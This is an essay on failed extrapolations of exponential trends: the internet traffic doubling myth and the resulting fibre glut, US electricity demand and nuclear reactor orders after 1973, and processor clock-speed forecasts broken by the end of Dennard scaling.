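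Universities are an odd sample for judging the whole internet, although Coffman and Odlyzko argued that they were the best one because their staff and students already had fast connections and tried new things first. In Coffman and Odlyzko's own data, traffic at Waterloo, on the Swiss network and on the Michigan network Merit grew steadily through 1995 and 1996, while backbone traffic as a whole grew about a hundredfold. The spurt came from millions of new home users, whom a university's traffic figures would not include. These records are good evidence on whether capacity creates demand, but they are weak evidence on whether another spurt was under way elsewhere, for which the carriers' own figures and data from the exchange points matter more.

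### Larry Roberts's fourfold estimate

By early 2001 the consensus had started to shift, though not everywhere. Odlyzko found a June 2001 report in which analysts at the bank CIBC repeated on the title page that traffic was "still doubling every 100 days", although two charts in the report showed it only slightly more than doubling each year.

Larry Roberts rejected both the old claim and the new estimate. He had led the team that designed the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, and was by then chief technology officer of Caspian Networks, a start-up that made network equipment. According to Lightwave's *Internet still growing dramatically, says Caspian Networks' CTO* (2001), he signed non-disclosure agreements with the 19 largest carriers and collected their traffic figures for April 2000, October 2000 and April 2001. He found traffic growing fourfold a year, up from an average of 2.8-fold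 since 1997. The Irish Times' *First accurate data-based assessment suggests Net booming* gave slightly different rates: 2.7-fold until January 2000, 3.6-fold for 2000 and fourfold in early 2001.

Roberts had better access to carriers than Coffman and Odlyzko, who had no systematic sample of them. But IT World Canada's *Internet alive and well, says founder* pointed out that his company, Caspian, would benefit from fast traffic growth because it was building a very large switch. Roberts replied that after 30 years in the industry he was "not going to twist the numbers", and that Caspian had needed the study to know what to build.

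In *Comments on the Larry Roberts and Caspian Networks study of Internet traffic*, written in late 2001, Odlyzko objected that none of the 19 carriers had publicly vouched for the data and that Roberts might have measured growth in capacity instead of traffic. Roberts had also written in January 2000 that traffic began growing fourfold a year in 1998, which contradicted his study's rate of 2.8-fold a year before 2000. The carrier Genuity had released a chart showing that its traffic grew very steadily at 2.2-fold a year over three and a half years.

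The revenue figures are the most useful evidence because they were public. Roberts thought prices were halving each year. If traffic was growing fourfold, carriers' internet revenue should have doubled each year, but it was growing by 30% to 50%. With revenue up 40%, fourfold traffic growth would require prices to fall by 65% a year, and Odlyzko doubted that they were falling even by half on most routes.

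Odlyzko conceded that Roberts could conceivably be right, since there was more than enough fibre in the ground for traffic to grow that fast. Some analysts blamed the collapse in telecoms shares on a sudden slowdown in traffic, and the head of Nortel, an equipment maker, claimed that traffic had fallen. Neither Roberts nor Odlyzko saw any sign of a slowdown or a fall. Traffic had grown rapidly throughout, but investors had expected several times as much.

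### Ten per cent of the bandwidth

Even a correct growth rate for the internet would have misled a company that applied it to all its traffic. At the end of 1997, the internet accounted for about a tenth of long-distance bandwidth in the United States. Telephone calls took 45%, and private lines, which companies lease to connect their own offices, took another 45% together with shared data services. Odlyzko gives growth rates of 100% a year for the internet, 40% for private lines and data services, and 10% for voice. The table projects each part over four years, first at those rates and then with the internet growing tenfold a year.

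| | Bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth a year | Bandwidth, end of 2001 | If the internet had grown tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 | 100,000 |
| Private lines and data services | 45 | 40% | 173 | 173 |
| Voice | 45 | 10% | 66 | 66 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 | 100,239 |

Total demand grows about fourfold in the first case and a thousandfold in the second. A planner who applied tenfold growth to the entire network, which Odlyzko counts as a separate mistake, would have expected a 10,000-fold increase.

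Odlyzko estimates in his slides that demand grew around fourfold over those four years, probably using this same calculation. The 40% is plausible even though private lines grew by only 15% to 20% a year in the 1998 paper, because the group also includes shared data services that were doubling annually. If each service grew at the rate in the 1998 paper, the total would rise 3.7-fold. If the internet grew at 70% or 150% a year instead of 100%, the total would rise 3.2-fold or 6.3-fold. Even Roberts's rates, the highest from anyone who had collected data, give only about 14-fold.

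Coffman and Odlyzko separately estimated the traffic that all these networks carried, including voice calls converted to bytes. It rose from about 48,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 to about 92,000 three years later, slightly less than double. Bandwidth grew faster because, to get quick responses, companies run data lines much emptier than telephone lines.

The mix also helps explain why the industry was ready to believe in astronomical growth. Around 1990, when voice dominated, carriers and equipment makers expected demand to grow about 10% a year, and many argued that they would never need to send several signals down one fibre. Private lines then overtook voice as the main user of capacity, and the internet overtook private lines. Even if each component grew at a constant rate, total growth would accelerate, because the fastest-growing component was becoming a larger share. In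 the table, total demand grows 33% in the first year and 51% in the fourth. People who had planned on the total had been too low several times in a row, so it was natural, though wrong, to overcorrect.

### The fibre that nobody needed

Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, carriers increased the miles of long-distance fibre in the United States about fivefold. Over the same period, engineers increased the data one fibre could carry about a hundredfold by sending many colours of light down it at once, each with its own signal. Together, these changes multiplied the network's potential capacity by about 500, while demand rose fourfold.

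Five times the fibre would have met the demand without better equipment, and better equipment on the old fibre would have met it with a great deal to spare. Together, the two changes expanded capacity by close to what the slower version of the popular forecast called for. If internet traffic had doubled every four months, as that version claimed, total demand would have grown about 410-fold in four years.

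The 500-fold figure refers to what the fibre could carry with the right equipment at each end, and carriers had not bought most of that equipment. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* asked why, if there was a glut of fibre, some calls from a Boston office still failed to get through to London. Most of the fibre was dark, meaning it was in the ground but carried no signal. Some estimates put the share in use as low as 3%. A facilities-based carrier typically had between 40 and 800 fibres along each route, according to Odlyzko, while almost every internet provider used a single channel of light on its main routes.

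At the end of 2002, total traffic on American internet backbones averaged about 300 billion bits per second. One fibre with the best equipment of the time could carry 800 billion. The internet could not have run over a single fibre, because networks need many routes and spare capacity for busy hours, but the comparison gives a rough idea of the excess capacity.

Carriers had also bought more working capacity than they could sell. AboveNet, the only large American provider that published detailed statistics, used an average of 18% of its backbone capacity in March 1999, 29% in February 2000 and 10% in April 2001. It had opened four large new lines in the spring of 2000. Data networks normally run far below capacity, so 10% would not be alarming by itself. The fall from 29% was a worse sign, because AboveNet's traffic was growing quickly but its capacity was growing faster.

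Dreazen reported that more than a dozen companies had built expensive networks because of the belief in 100-day doubling, and then had to compete for a modest amount of business. Data transmission prices had risen through most of the 1990s, but by 2001 they had fallen dramatically across the Atlantic and on the main American routes. In late 2002 a customer could buy a connection to the rest of the internet for about $150 a month per million bits per second. At that price, with connections 30% full, carrying all US backbone traffic was worth about $2 billion a year. The American market for internet connections, excluding homes and web hosting, was worth about $15 billion, most of which went to the local ends of the network.

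Cheaper transmission would have hurt the carriers even if they had built less. If traffic doubles each year while the cost of carrying each unit halves, total spending stays flat. With the same fall in cost, tenfold yearly growth in traffic would have raised spending fivefold each year, and many business plans assumed something like that. Coffman and Odlyzko thought that yearly doubling would roughly keep pace with progress in transmission technology, so they saw no reason to expect the huge rise in spending that investors had paid for.

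Global Crossing, which had built undersea and long-distance networks, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, though its failure had more than one cause because it had also falsified its accounts. According to Odlyzko, by the end of 2002 the capital markets were closed to telecoms, and there was so much excess long-distance fibre that people should think of it as a free resource.

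Odlyzko did not think the myth had been purely harmful. Technological forecasting has a poor record, and he pointed out that false expectations had produced successes before. The designers of the ARPANET expected sending data in packets to be more reliable than the telephone network and to use lines more efficiently. By 2001 neither expectation had come true, but the network had succeeded anyway, partly through email, which was not an original aim. The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days had at least convinced people that old habits of planning were obsolete. Companies still sold capacity on undersea cables in 25-year contracts, for example, although a customer whose traffic doubled annually would need eight times as much capacity after three years. But Odlyzko added that annual doubling led to the same conclusion without the exaggeration.

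In his slides, he credits the engineers with having "successfully met the challenge" of unrealistic business plans. It is hard to know how much of the hundredfold gain per fibre they would have achieved without those plans. Investors bore the cost, and network users benefited from cheaper transmission.

### The correctors' own forecast

Coffman and Odlyzko corrected the growth rate, then extrapolated from the corrected figure. In 1998 they saw no reason to expect a slowdown in the next decade. In 2001 they proposed a "Moore's Law" for data traffic, named after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and expected traffic to keep doubling each year for the rest of the decade. If it did, they thought, the supply of fibre and the demand for it might roughly balance within a few years.

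Coffman and Odlyzko had much better grounds than anyone who had repeated the 100-day claim. Their evidence covered many institutions and many years. When Odlyzko criticised Roberts, he used a chart from Roberts's own presentation to calculate that traffic had grown an average of 1.94-fold a year from 1970 to 1995, almost exactly the doubling that he and Coffman were seeing. They could also explain where the data would come from, since the world's disk storage was doubling about once a year and disks already held far more than the networks could have moved in a decade. And people who predicted that similar trends in computing would end had been wrong for a long time.

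Coffman and Odlyzko also recorded reasons to doubt that data traffic would keep doubling each year. Traffic depends on what users choose to do, so any regular trend in it is more fragile than one in chip manufacturing. At various companies, growth had already slowed from doubling each year to doubling every 18 or 24 months. Some analysts expected overall growth to fall to around 50% a year by about 2005. Coffman and Odlyzko considered a return to the 30% that had been normal before the internet, but did not expect it. They also described an earlier trend in their own industry that had broken. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970, a rate that would have led to 200 billion modems by 2000. Growth in the 1970s instead seems to have followed the 25% to 30% a year that forecasters had projected around 1970.

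The forecast held for a while. Odlyzko's *Internet Traffic Growth* (2003) still found traffic close to doubling each year. By 2008 growth had slowed, and his *Internet evolution and misleading networking myths* put it mostly at 50% to 60% a year, both in the United States and worldwide. McKinsey and J.P. Morgan had been about right in 2001 when they forecast that growth would fall to 60% a year. Roberts had dismissed their forecast, according to Caslon's *Traffic and Access*.

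Growth in Hong Kong's internet traffic slowed much more sharply. Year-on-year growth each February from 2004 to 2008 was 431%, 122%, 61%, 30% and 11%. A forecast based on the growth rate up to 2004 would have been badly wrong a year later.

The University of Minnesota's estimates for 2002 to 2011, from a project Odlyzko set up after moving there, imply that traffic grew about 50% a year. Over the eight years from the end of 2002, the annual doubling that Coffman and Odlyzko forecast would have multiplied traffic by 256, whereas 50% growth multiplied it by about 26. Their forecast would therefore have been about ten times too high by the end of 2010. They had answered well the questions of whether anyone had measured the growth rate properly and whether it was still current. Their case that it would last rested on its past regularity and an argument that there would always be more data to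 send. The supply of data did keep growing, but that didn't mean people would send it at the same pace.

One likely reason for the slowdown is that the number of subscribers cannot double once more than half the population has signed up. They had noted this limit but expected faster home connections and new uses such as file sharing to make up the difference by increasing the traffic per person.

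Revenue did not recover either, because costs kept falling. Odlyzko calculated in 2008 that if traffic grows 50% while the cost of carrying each unit falls 33%, total spending stays flat.

At 50% growth a year from the end of 2002, American backbone traffic would have reached about 4 million terabytes a month by the end of 2011, more than a thousand times its 1997 level. That is a steady flow of about 12 trillion bits per second, which 15 fibres could have carried with 2002 equipment.

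## US electricity demand: seven per cent a year until 1973

American electricity demand has a much longer record than internet traffic. Utilities metered what they sold, so nobody had to estimate the total from modem speeds or exchange-point figures, as with internet traffic. From the end of the Second World War until 1973, demand grew by about 7% a year, doubling roughly every ten years. In *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, put the growth at 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972. To keep up, generating capacity rose from 102,000 megawatts in 1955 to 480,000 megawatts in 1975, an average of 8% a year, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*.

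Utilities had to rely on forecasts because they had a duty to supply enough power and large plants took years to build. When Jersey Central Power and Light ordered a reactor for Oyster Creek, New Jersey, in December 1963, it planned to start running it in 1969. Later reactors took longer. By 1984, a utility that wanted a new reactor in the 1990s had to order it before the end of the 1980s.

Suppose a plant takes ten years to build. A utility that expects demand to grow 7.1% a year must have almost as much capacity on order as it already owns, because at that rate demand will nearly double by the time the plants open. If demand grows 2.6% a year instead, it will be only 29% higher when the plants open, and the utility will own about one and a half times the capacity it needs.

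Building too little capacity also caused problems, and customers noticed them sooner than the problems of building too much. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), a history written for the Department of Energy, describes brownouts in the late 1960s and again along the east coast in the summer of 1970. Most utilities in the early 1970s forecast demand by extending a trend line, without considering economic growth or the price of electricity. This method had worked for a long time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later wrote of a "satisfying agreement" between energy forecasts and experience when energy prices rose no faster than inflation.

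### Prices and the end of the trend

In October 1973 Arab oil exporters stopped shipments to the United States, and a second oil shock followed in 1979. From 1973 to 1982 electricity demand grew by 2.6% a year, well under half the old rate.

Prices explain much of the change. After inflation, the price of electricity had fallen for twenty years, but from 1970 to 1982 it rose by about 4% a year. Economists measure buyers' response to price using the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is −0.5, a 10% price rise leaves demand about 5% lower than it would otherwise have been.

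Buyers respond slowly to price rises because they keep refrigerators and factory motors for years. The OTA reported price elasticities of demand of −0.1 to −0.2 in the short run and −0.5 to −1.0 in the long run. Twelve years of 4% increases make electricity 60% more expensive. With an elasticity of −0.5, demand ends up at 1.6^(−0.5), or 79%, of what it would have been, and with −1.0 it ends up at about 62%. This takes roughly 2 to 4 percentage points off the annual growth rate over the twelve years. The actual rate fell by 4.5 points.

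The match is only approximate. All the published estimates of elasticity used data from before 1973, and nobody knew whether the long run meant four years or more than ten. If it meant more than ten, customers would still be responding to the price rises of the 1970s in the early 1990s. The OTA calculated that, even with economic growth fixed at 2.5% a year, plausible assumptions about prices and elasticities gave electricity demand growth of 1.1% to 4% a year.

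Anyone who extended the old trend line was therefore also assuming that electricity would keep getting cheaper, even though the calculation did not include price.

The economy also slowed, and it changed in ways that reduced the need for electricity. In the 1960s electricity use grew about twice as fast as the economy, and in the 1970s at about the same rate. Thirteen industries, including aluminium, steel and basic chemicals, used half of all industrial electricity, and several of them had stopped growing. Output of primary metals fell by about 1% a year between the early and late 1970s. From 1974 to 1980 the chemicals industry grew 4.5% a year, but its output of oxygen and chlorine, which take a lot of electricity to make, grew only 1% to 2% a year.

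Some uses of electricity were also close to their limit. Households in California's Sacramento valley began buying air conditioners in the 1960s, and by the late 1970s nearly all of them had one. The California Energy Commission argued that this source of growth was almost exhausted, and correctly concluded that growth in electricity demand would slow. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of long-term American energy forecasts, points out that the argument could have failed if people had built larger houses or cooled them more. But electricity use for home air conditioning changed little between 1975 and 1999.

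In the 1960s Chauncey Starr, a prominent energy forecaster, noted that the share of US energy used to make electricity had grown 2.6% a year for decades, and he projected that it would reach 50% by 2000. That growth could not have continued indefinitely, because the share would have passed 100% about 27 years later. The actual share in 2000 was 33%.

### The utilities' forecasts, 1974 to 1992

From 1974 the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, published an annual ten-year forecast based on the utilities' own projections. On one chart, the forecasts spread out like a fan, each below the one before. In *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (1989), Nelson, Peck and Uhler wrote that the projections had proved too high and that NERC had lowered its forecast growth rate every year.

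The forecasts from 1977 onwards come from *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (1994), published by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a federal research centre. The rate had fallen every year since 1974, so the three earlier forecasts must all have been above 5.7%. The last column shows how much demand would grow over ten years at each rate.

| Forecast made in | Growth a year over the next ten years | Total growth over ten years |
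|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 74% |
| 1978 | 5.2% | 66% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 58% |
| 1980 | 4.0% | 48% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 40% |
| 1982 | 3.0% | 34% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 32% |
| 1984 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 1985 and 1986 | 2.2% | 24% |
| 1987 | 2.1% | 23% |
| 1988 | 2.0% | 22% |
| 1989 | 1.9% | 21% |
| 1990 to 1992 | 2.0% | 22% |

Utilities took about ten years to adjust to slower growth. In 1974 the output of investor-owned utilities fell. Some forecasters expected 7% growth to resume from the lower level, while others thought the long-run rate might fall to perhaps 5%. Demand grew 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, but no NERC forecast was that low until 1984. The OTA observed that utilities went on finishing plants they had started before they recognised slow growth as normal. The same "assumption drag" had affected the American Social Security forecasts.

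The forecasts were too high for only part of the period. According to NREL, demand grew in the 1980s at about half the 6% a year that some forecasters had projected in the late 1970s, or roughly 3%. The 1982 forecast was therefore about right, but utilities kept cutting their projections for another seven years. Demand then exceeded the forecasts, and utilities raised them slightly.

*NERC summary load forecasts*, an industry-sponsored review by National Economic Research Associates, examined the forecasts from 1974 to 1983. It suggested that utilities had not foreseen the economic slowdown, and that they had either expected higher prices to be temporary or underestimated how strongly customers would respond. Utilities could reasonably have missed the slowdown and the price rise in 1974, but they were still forecasting 4% growth in 1980, when electricity prices had been rising for most of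 a decade.

### Reactors ordered on the trend

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, projected that nuclear plants would supply a rising share of a growing demand for electricity. In 1962 it reported to President Kennedy that reactors could generate as much as two-thirds of the country's electricity by 2000, though it cautioned that this was optimistic. Craig and colleagues write that the AEC designed its 1962 forecast of electricity demand to sell nuclear plants. Like UUNET with internet traffic, the AEC stood to gain if others believed its growth figure.

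The first commercial orders seemed to confirm the forecast. General Electric agreed to build Oyster Creek at a fixed price, and within four years utilities had ordered 75 large nuclear plants. Holl and colleagues point out that by 1967 utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 MW when the largest in operation produced 255 MW. Most of the new designs therefore relied on extrapolation from much smaller plants.

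Like NERC's forecasts, the official forecasts of nuclear capacity for 2000 fell, but they started much further above the outcome. The figures are in gigawatts (GW), or thousands of megawatts. A typical large reactor produces slightly more than one gigawatt.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Nuclear capacity expected in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Atomic Energy Commission | 825 to 1,500 GW |
| 1974 | Atomic Energy Commission, low case | 850 GW |
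| 1975 | Energy Research and Development Administration, low case | 625 GW |
| 1979 | General Accounting Office | 340 GW |

Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded the AEC's 1974 forecast and the 1975 forecast of the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over the AEC's research that year. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, based the 340 GW on what the government expected before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. *Nuclear Power Development* (Bodanski, 2004) lists 104 American reactors in operation in November 2003, with a combined capacity of 98 GW, which supplied 20% of the country's electricity. The AEC's low case of 1974 was more than eight times that capacity.

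Slower demand growth explains only part of this error. Nuclear power also gained a much smaller share of the market than the AEC had expected. After inflation, the cost of a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold between plants finished in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, while the cost of a coal plant roughly tripled. The oil embargo made the government more hopeful about reactors. In November 1974 its Project Independence report, a plan to end reliance on imported oil, projected that nuclear plants would make up more than half of generating capacity by the twenty-first century.

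The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost* reports that by the end of September 1974 utilities had deferred 70 reactors already on order. It attributes the deferrals to falling demand and the difficulty of raising money during high inflation. The Three Mile Island accident later turned public opinion against new plants, but utilities were already cancelling orders by then. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*, they cancelled 40 reactor orders in the four years before the accident and another 61 in the six years after it.

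By 1984, utilities had cancelled about 110 GW of the 246 GW of nuclear capacity they had ever ordered. They had cancelled or indefinitely deferred every reactor ordered since 1975. They had spent at least $50 million at each of 26 abandoned sites, for a total of almost $10 billion.

In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of public utilities in Washington State, set out to build five reactors at once to meet the growth in demand that regional planners expected. Costs rose several-fold and demand growth slowed. In January 1982 the consortium abandoned two of the reactors, for which it had sold $2.25 billion of bonds. A group of 88 utilities had promised to repay the money whether or not the plants ever produced power, but in June 1983 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the Washington utilities among them had lacked the authority to make that promise. The consortium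 defaulted the next month, then the largest municipal bond default in American history. Only one of the five reactors ever opened. The forecasts help explain why the consortium started so many, but without the court's ruling the utilities' customers would have had to pay for the two abandoned reactors.

The plants that utilities did finish left them with too much capacity. Between 1973 and 1982 they added almost 50% to the country's generating capacity, while demand rose by about 26%. The reserve margin, the amount by which capacity exceeds peak demand, rose from 21% to a high of about 37% and was still 33% in 1982. Hemphill (1984) gives a record 57% for 1982 because he counted all installed capacity, including plants that could not run at the peak. Without those plants, his figure is 39%.

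Utilities had borrowed heavily to build. At the start of the 1970s, almost 80% had one of the two highest credit ratings. By the early 1980s, none had the highest rating and fewer than a quarter had the second highest.

### The forecasts for 2000 in retrospect

Forecasters in the 1970s often projected energy use to 2000 because it was a round number, which made their work easy to check later. Craig and colleagues compared actual use in that year with dozens of projections of total US energy use that the Department of Energy had collected. The country used 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), at the very bottom of the projected range.

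The last official forecast before the 1973 embargo projected 201 exajoules, assuming that energy use would keep growing 3.6% a year, as it had for about two decades. By 1975 one of the same forecasters had cut this to 172, still 67% too high. The research institute Resources for the Future had come closer in 1963, with 141 exajoules. The later forecasters had ten more years of data, but energy use grew unusually fast in those years, and the extra data made their forecast worse, as it had for Pearl and colleagues in 1940.

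The 1963 study also shows how a forecast can be right by luck. Its forecast for 1980 was almost exactly right because demand grew faster than projected in the 1960s and slower in the 1970s, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

Craig and colleagues cite a review of utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982, which found that statistical models using prices and incomes did no better than trend lines and judgement. In 1979 the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson were about right on oil and electricity prices for 2000, but their forecast of energy use was more than 60% too high. Similar models from 1980 match actual energy use in 2000 only if prices are set several times higher than they really were. Price elasticity, at least as economists had estimated it from earlier data, therefore cannot explain the whole change. Craig and colleagues give most weight to the economy's ability to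 use energy more efficiently, which the forecasters had not foreseen.

Amory Lovins, an energy analyst, had foreseen it. In 1976 he argued that the United States could take a "soft path", using energy much more efficiently and replacing fossil and nuclear fuel with renewable sources. His estimate of energy use in 2000 was lower than almost everyone else's and almost exactly right. In a survey of close to 200 energy specialists, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave the analysis behind his work an E, the lowest grade, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A−. Both groups gave his work top marks for the attention it received.

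Lovins was right about the total but wrong about much else. He expected renewable sources to supply 26% of energy in 2000, and they supplied 7%. He expected no nuclear power. In his scenario energy use was falling by the end of the century, but it rose 1.7% a year in the 1990s. He was also describing what the country could choose to do rather than predicting what it would do. His scenario is still useful evidence, because the engineering calculations behind it showed in 1976 that demand could grow much more slowly without a collapse in living standards, a possibility most other forecasters had left out of their ranges.

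The embargo excuses some of the forecasters' errors, because nobody could have been expected to predict it. Hans Landsberg, who led the 1963 study, wrote two decades later that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing". But the embargo does not excuse NERC's forecast of 5.7% growth in 1977, more than three years after it happened. Craig and colleagues add that a forecast of trouble can prompt people to avoid it, so an inaccurate forecast may still have been useful. That is true of warnings, but a utility that had ordered two reactors because of a forecast needed it to be accurate.

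Unlike the people who repeated the internet claim, the utilities had measured their growth rate properly, and it was still current when they used it in the early 1970s. They had more than 25 years of data, compared with two for internet traffic. But at 7% a year, demand had doubled only about two and a half times since the late 1940s, and electricity had been getting cheaper for most of that period. The record therefore contained almost no evidence of how demand would respond to rising prices.

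Electricity demand grew more slowly than internet traffic, which limited the damage from bad forecasts. A utility that planned for 7.1% growth and got 2.6% had only about 4% too much capacity after one year, whereas a carrier that planned for traffic to double every 100 days had about six times the capacity it needed. Utilities had years to notice the error and cancel unfinished plants.

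## Processor speed and transistor counts: one trend stopped, the other went on

Utilities that extended their trend line also assumed that electricity would keep getting cheaper. Chip companies made a similar hidden assumption about voltage when they extended two trends, the number of transistors on a chip and its clock speed. Both had grown exponentially for decades. Clock speeds levelled off around 2005, while transistor counts kept rising.

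A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a processor's clock is the regular signal that sets the pace of its switching. One gigahertz (GHz) means a billion ticks a second. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that the doubling would slow to every two years in the 1980s. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, plotted Intel's leading processors from the company's first to the Pentium 4 and found that their transistor counts had doubled every 1.96 years.

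People have quoted Moore's law with doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months. Over ten years, doubling every 18 months gives 100-fold growth, while doubling every 24 months gives 32-fold growth. The law has lasted partly because people lengthened the doubling time when growth slowed and still called it Moore's law.

Clock speed grew about as fast. *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005), a lecture by an Intel engineer, gives speeds of 0.1 GHz for 1991, 0.4 GHz for 1997, 2 GHz for 2001 and 3.8 GHz for 2005. Speed doubled every 2.7 years on average over those 14 years, but every 1.7 years between 1997 and 2001 and every 4.3 years between 2001 and 2005.

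### Dennard's rule

Processor speed and transistor counts rose together because of a rule about shrinking transistors. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when engineers reduce a transistor's voltage and all its dimensions by the same factor.

The power that a chip uses in switching is

P = C · V² · f

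where C is the capacitance (the charge that the switching parts take on for each volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers make everything 1.4 times smaller, which halves the area of each transistor.

1. Each transistor's capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4. Halving the area would halve it, but the insulating layer is also 1.4 times thinner, which raises it again.
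2. The voltage falls by 1.4, so the electric field inside the transistor stays the same and it works as before.
3. The transistor switches 1.4 times faster, so the clock can run 1.4 times faster.
4. Each transistor's power changes by (1/1.4) × (1/1.4)² × 1.4, which is one half.
5. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the power per square millimetre does not change.

Every shrink therefore gave customers twice the transistors and a 40% faster clock, with no increase in heat. The result is very different if the voltage stays the same, as the table shows for one shrink of an imaginary 100-watt chip.

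| | Before the shrink | After, with lower voltage | After, with the same voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 100 million | 200 million | 200 million |
| Total capacitance (relative) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Voltage | 1.2 V | 0.85 V | 1.2 V |
| Clock speed | 2 GHz | 2.8 GHz | 2.8 GHz |
| Power | 100 W | 100 W | 200 W |

A second shrink at the same voltage would raise the chip's power to 400 watts. Even if the designers left the clock at 2 GHz, one shrink would raise the power to 141 watts.

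*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, acknowledges that the industry never followed Dennard's rule exactly. In the 1990s Intel's clock speeds rose much faster than the rule predicted. According to Gelsinger, the company's transistors shrank from 1.0 to 0.18 micrometres in a decade, which under the rule would have made the clock 5.6 times faster. The clock actually became 50 times faster, and he attributed a factor of 13 to manufacturing and 4 to chip design. Part of the extra speed came from lowering the voltage more slowly than the rule required, which makes transistors faster but hotter. Over the decade, the power of a desktop processor rose from a few watts to more than 50, an increase that couldn't be repeated many times.

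### The forecasts of 10 gigahertz and more

Intel's earlier forecast had instead been too low on speed. In 1989 the company extended 20 years of data and predicted that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 MHz. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors, close to the forecast, but ran at 1.5 GHz, six times the predicted speed. Gelsinger concluded that Intel had underestimated what was possible.

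In August 2001, the day after Intel launched a 2 GHz Pentium 4, its executive Paul Otellini told developers that the design would scale to 10 GHz over its lifetime (Otellini (2001), in *Keynote Transcript*). *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt*, an article on the hardware site AnandTech, had already predicted 8 to 10 GHz by 2005. AnandTech reasoned that Intel's previous design was on its way to a ninefold increase in clock speed, so a similar increase for the Pentium 4 was not far-fetched. The estimate also depended on a supply voltage of about 0.85 volts.

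Gelsinger went further and predicted in 2001 that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. This was below the trend, since doubling every two years from 1.5 GHz would have given 48 GHz. A year later, as Intel's chief technology officer, he told a trade show that the typical desktop computer of 2010 would run at 30 GHz, according to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002).

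The paper that forecast 20 to 30 GHz also explains why that speed was unlikely. Gelsinger calculated what would happen to power if transistor counts and clock speeds kept doubling every two years while voltage fell only a little. He called the resulting power levels through 2008 "excessive and prohibitively large for any practical application", and wrote that business as usual would not work. He recommended putting several processors on one chip. He identified the constraint correctly but still expected the clock to become more than ten times faster.

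The industry also had a joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which chipmakers and their suppliers revised every two years. The 1999 edition's clock speed forecasts of 2.1 GHz for 2001 and 4.15 GHz for 2005 (Design & Reuse, 2001) were nearly right. Later editions were less accurate. The 2001 edition forecast 5.2 GHz for 2005 and 6.7 GHz for 2007 (table reproduced in Kahng, 2002), and the 2003 edition raised the 2007 figure to 9.3 GHz (ITRS, 2003).

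| Year forecast | Forecast by | Forecast (GHz) | Leading Intel desktop chip (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Intel, 1989 | over 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 2005 | Roadmap, 1999 | 4.15 | 3.8 |
| 2005 | AnandTech, about 2000 | 8 to 10 | 3.8 |
| 2005 | Roadmap, 2001, 2003 and 2005 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 2007 | Roadmap, 2001 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 2007 | Roadmap, 2003 and 2005 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| 2007 | Roadmap, 2007 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
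| 2010 | Gelsinger, 2001 | 20 to 30 | under 4 |
| 2010 | Roadmap, 2003 and 2005 | 15.1 | under 4 |
| 2010 | Roadmap, 2007 | 5.9 | under 4 |
| 2020 | Roadmap, 2005 | 73.1 | 5.3, in short bursts |
| 2022 | Roadmap, 2007 | 14.3 | 5.8, in short bursts |

The comparison slightly overstates the forecast error, because the roadmap's tables give the "local" clock, the speed that small groups of transistors could reach, and a whole chip usually runs slower. But that difference can't explain a gap of four times or more in 2010.

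The 2003 edition's own figures were enough to show that its clock speeds were not feasible. In its tables, features shrink 5.6-fold between 2003 and 2018 on a chip of constant size, so total capacitance rises 5.6-fold. Voltage falls only from 1.2 to 0.7 volts, and clock speed rises 18-fold, from 3 to 53 GHz. By P = C · V² · f, power would rise 34-fold, but the power table allows only a doubling, from 149 to 300 watts. Designers could have narrowed this 17-fold gap by filling more of the chip with memory, which uses much less power, but they could hardly have closed it.

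Others then treated the forecasts as data. The chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, from Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), uses measured speeds up to 1999, but all its points from 2001 to 2016 are industry forecasts from the roadmap's 2002 update.

### Why the clock stopped

Dennard's rule requires the supply voltage to fall each time transistors shrink, and by the early 2000s it could not fall much further. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they must also lower the threshold or the transistor will switch slowly. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely. The current that leaks through it grows about tenfold for every 0.1 volts the threshold drops, so after enough shrinks a chip loses a large share of its power to leakage.

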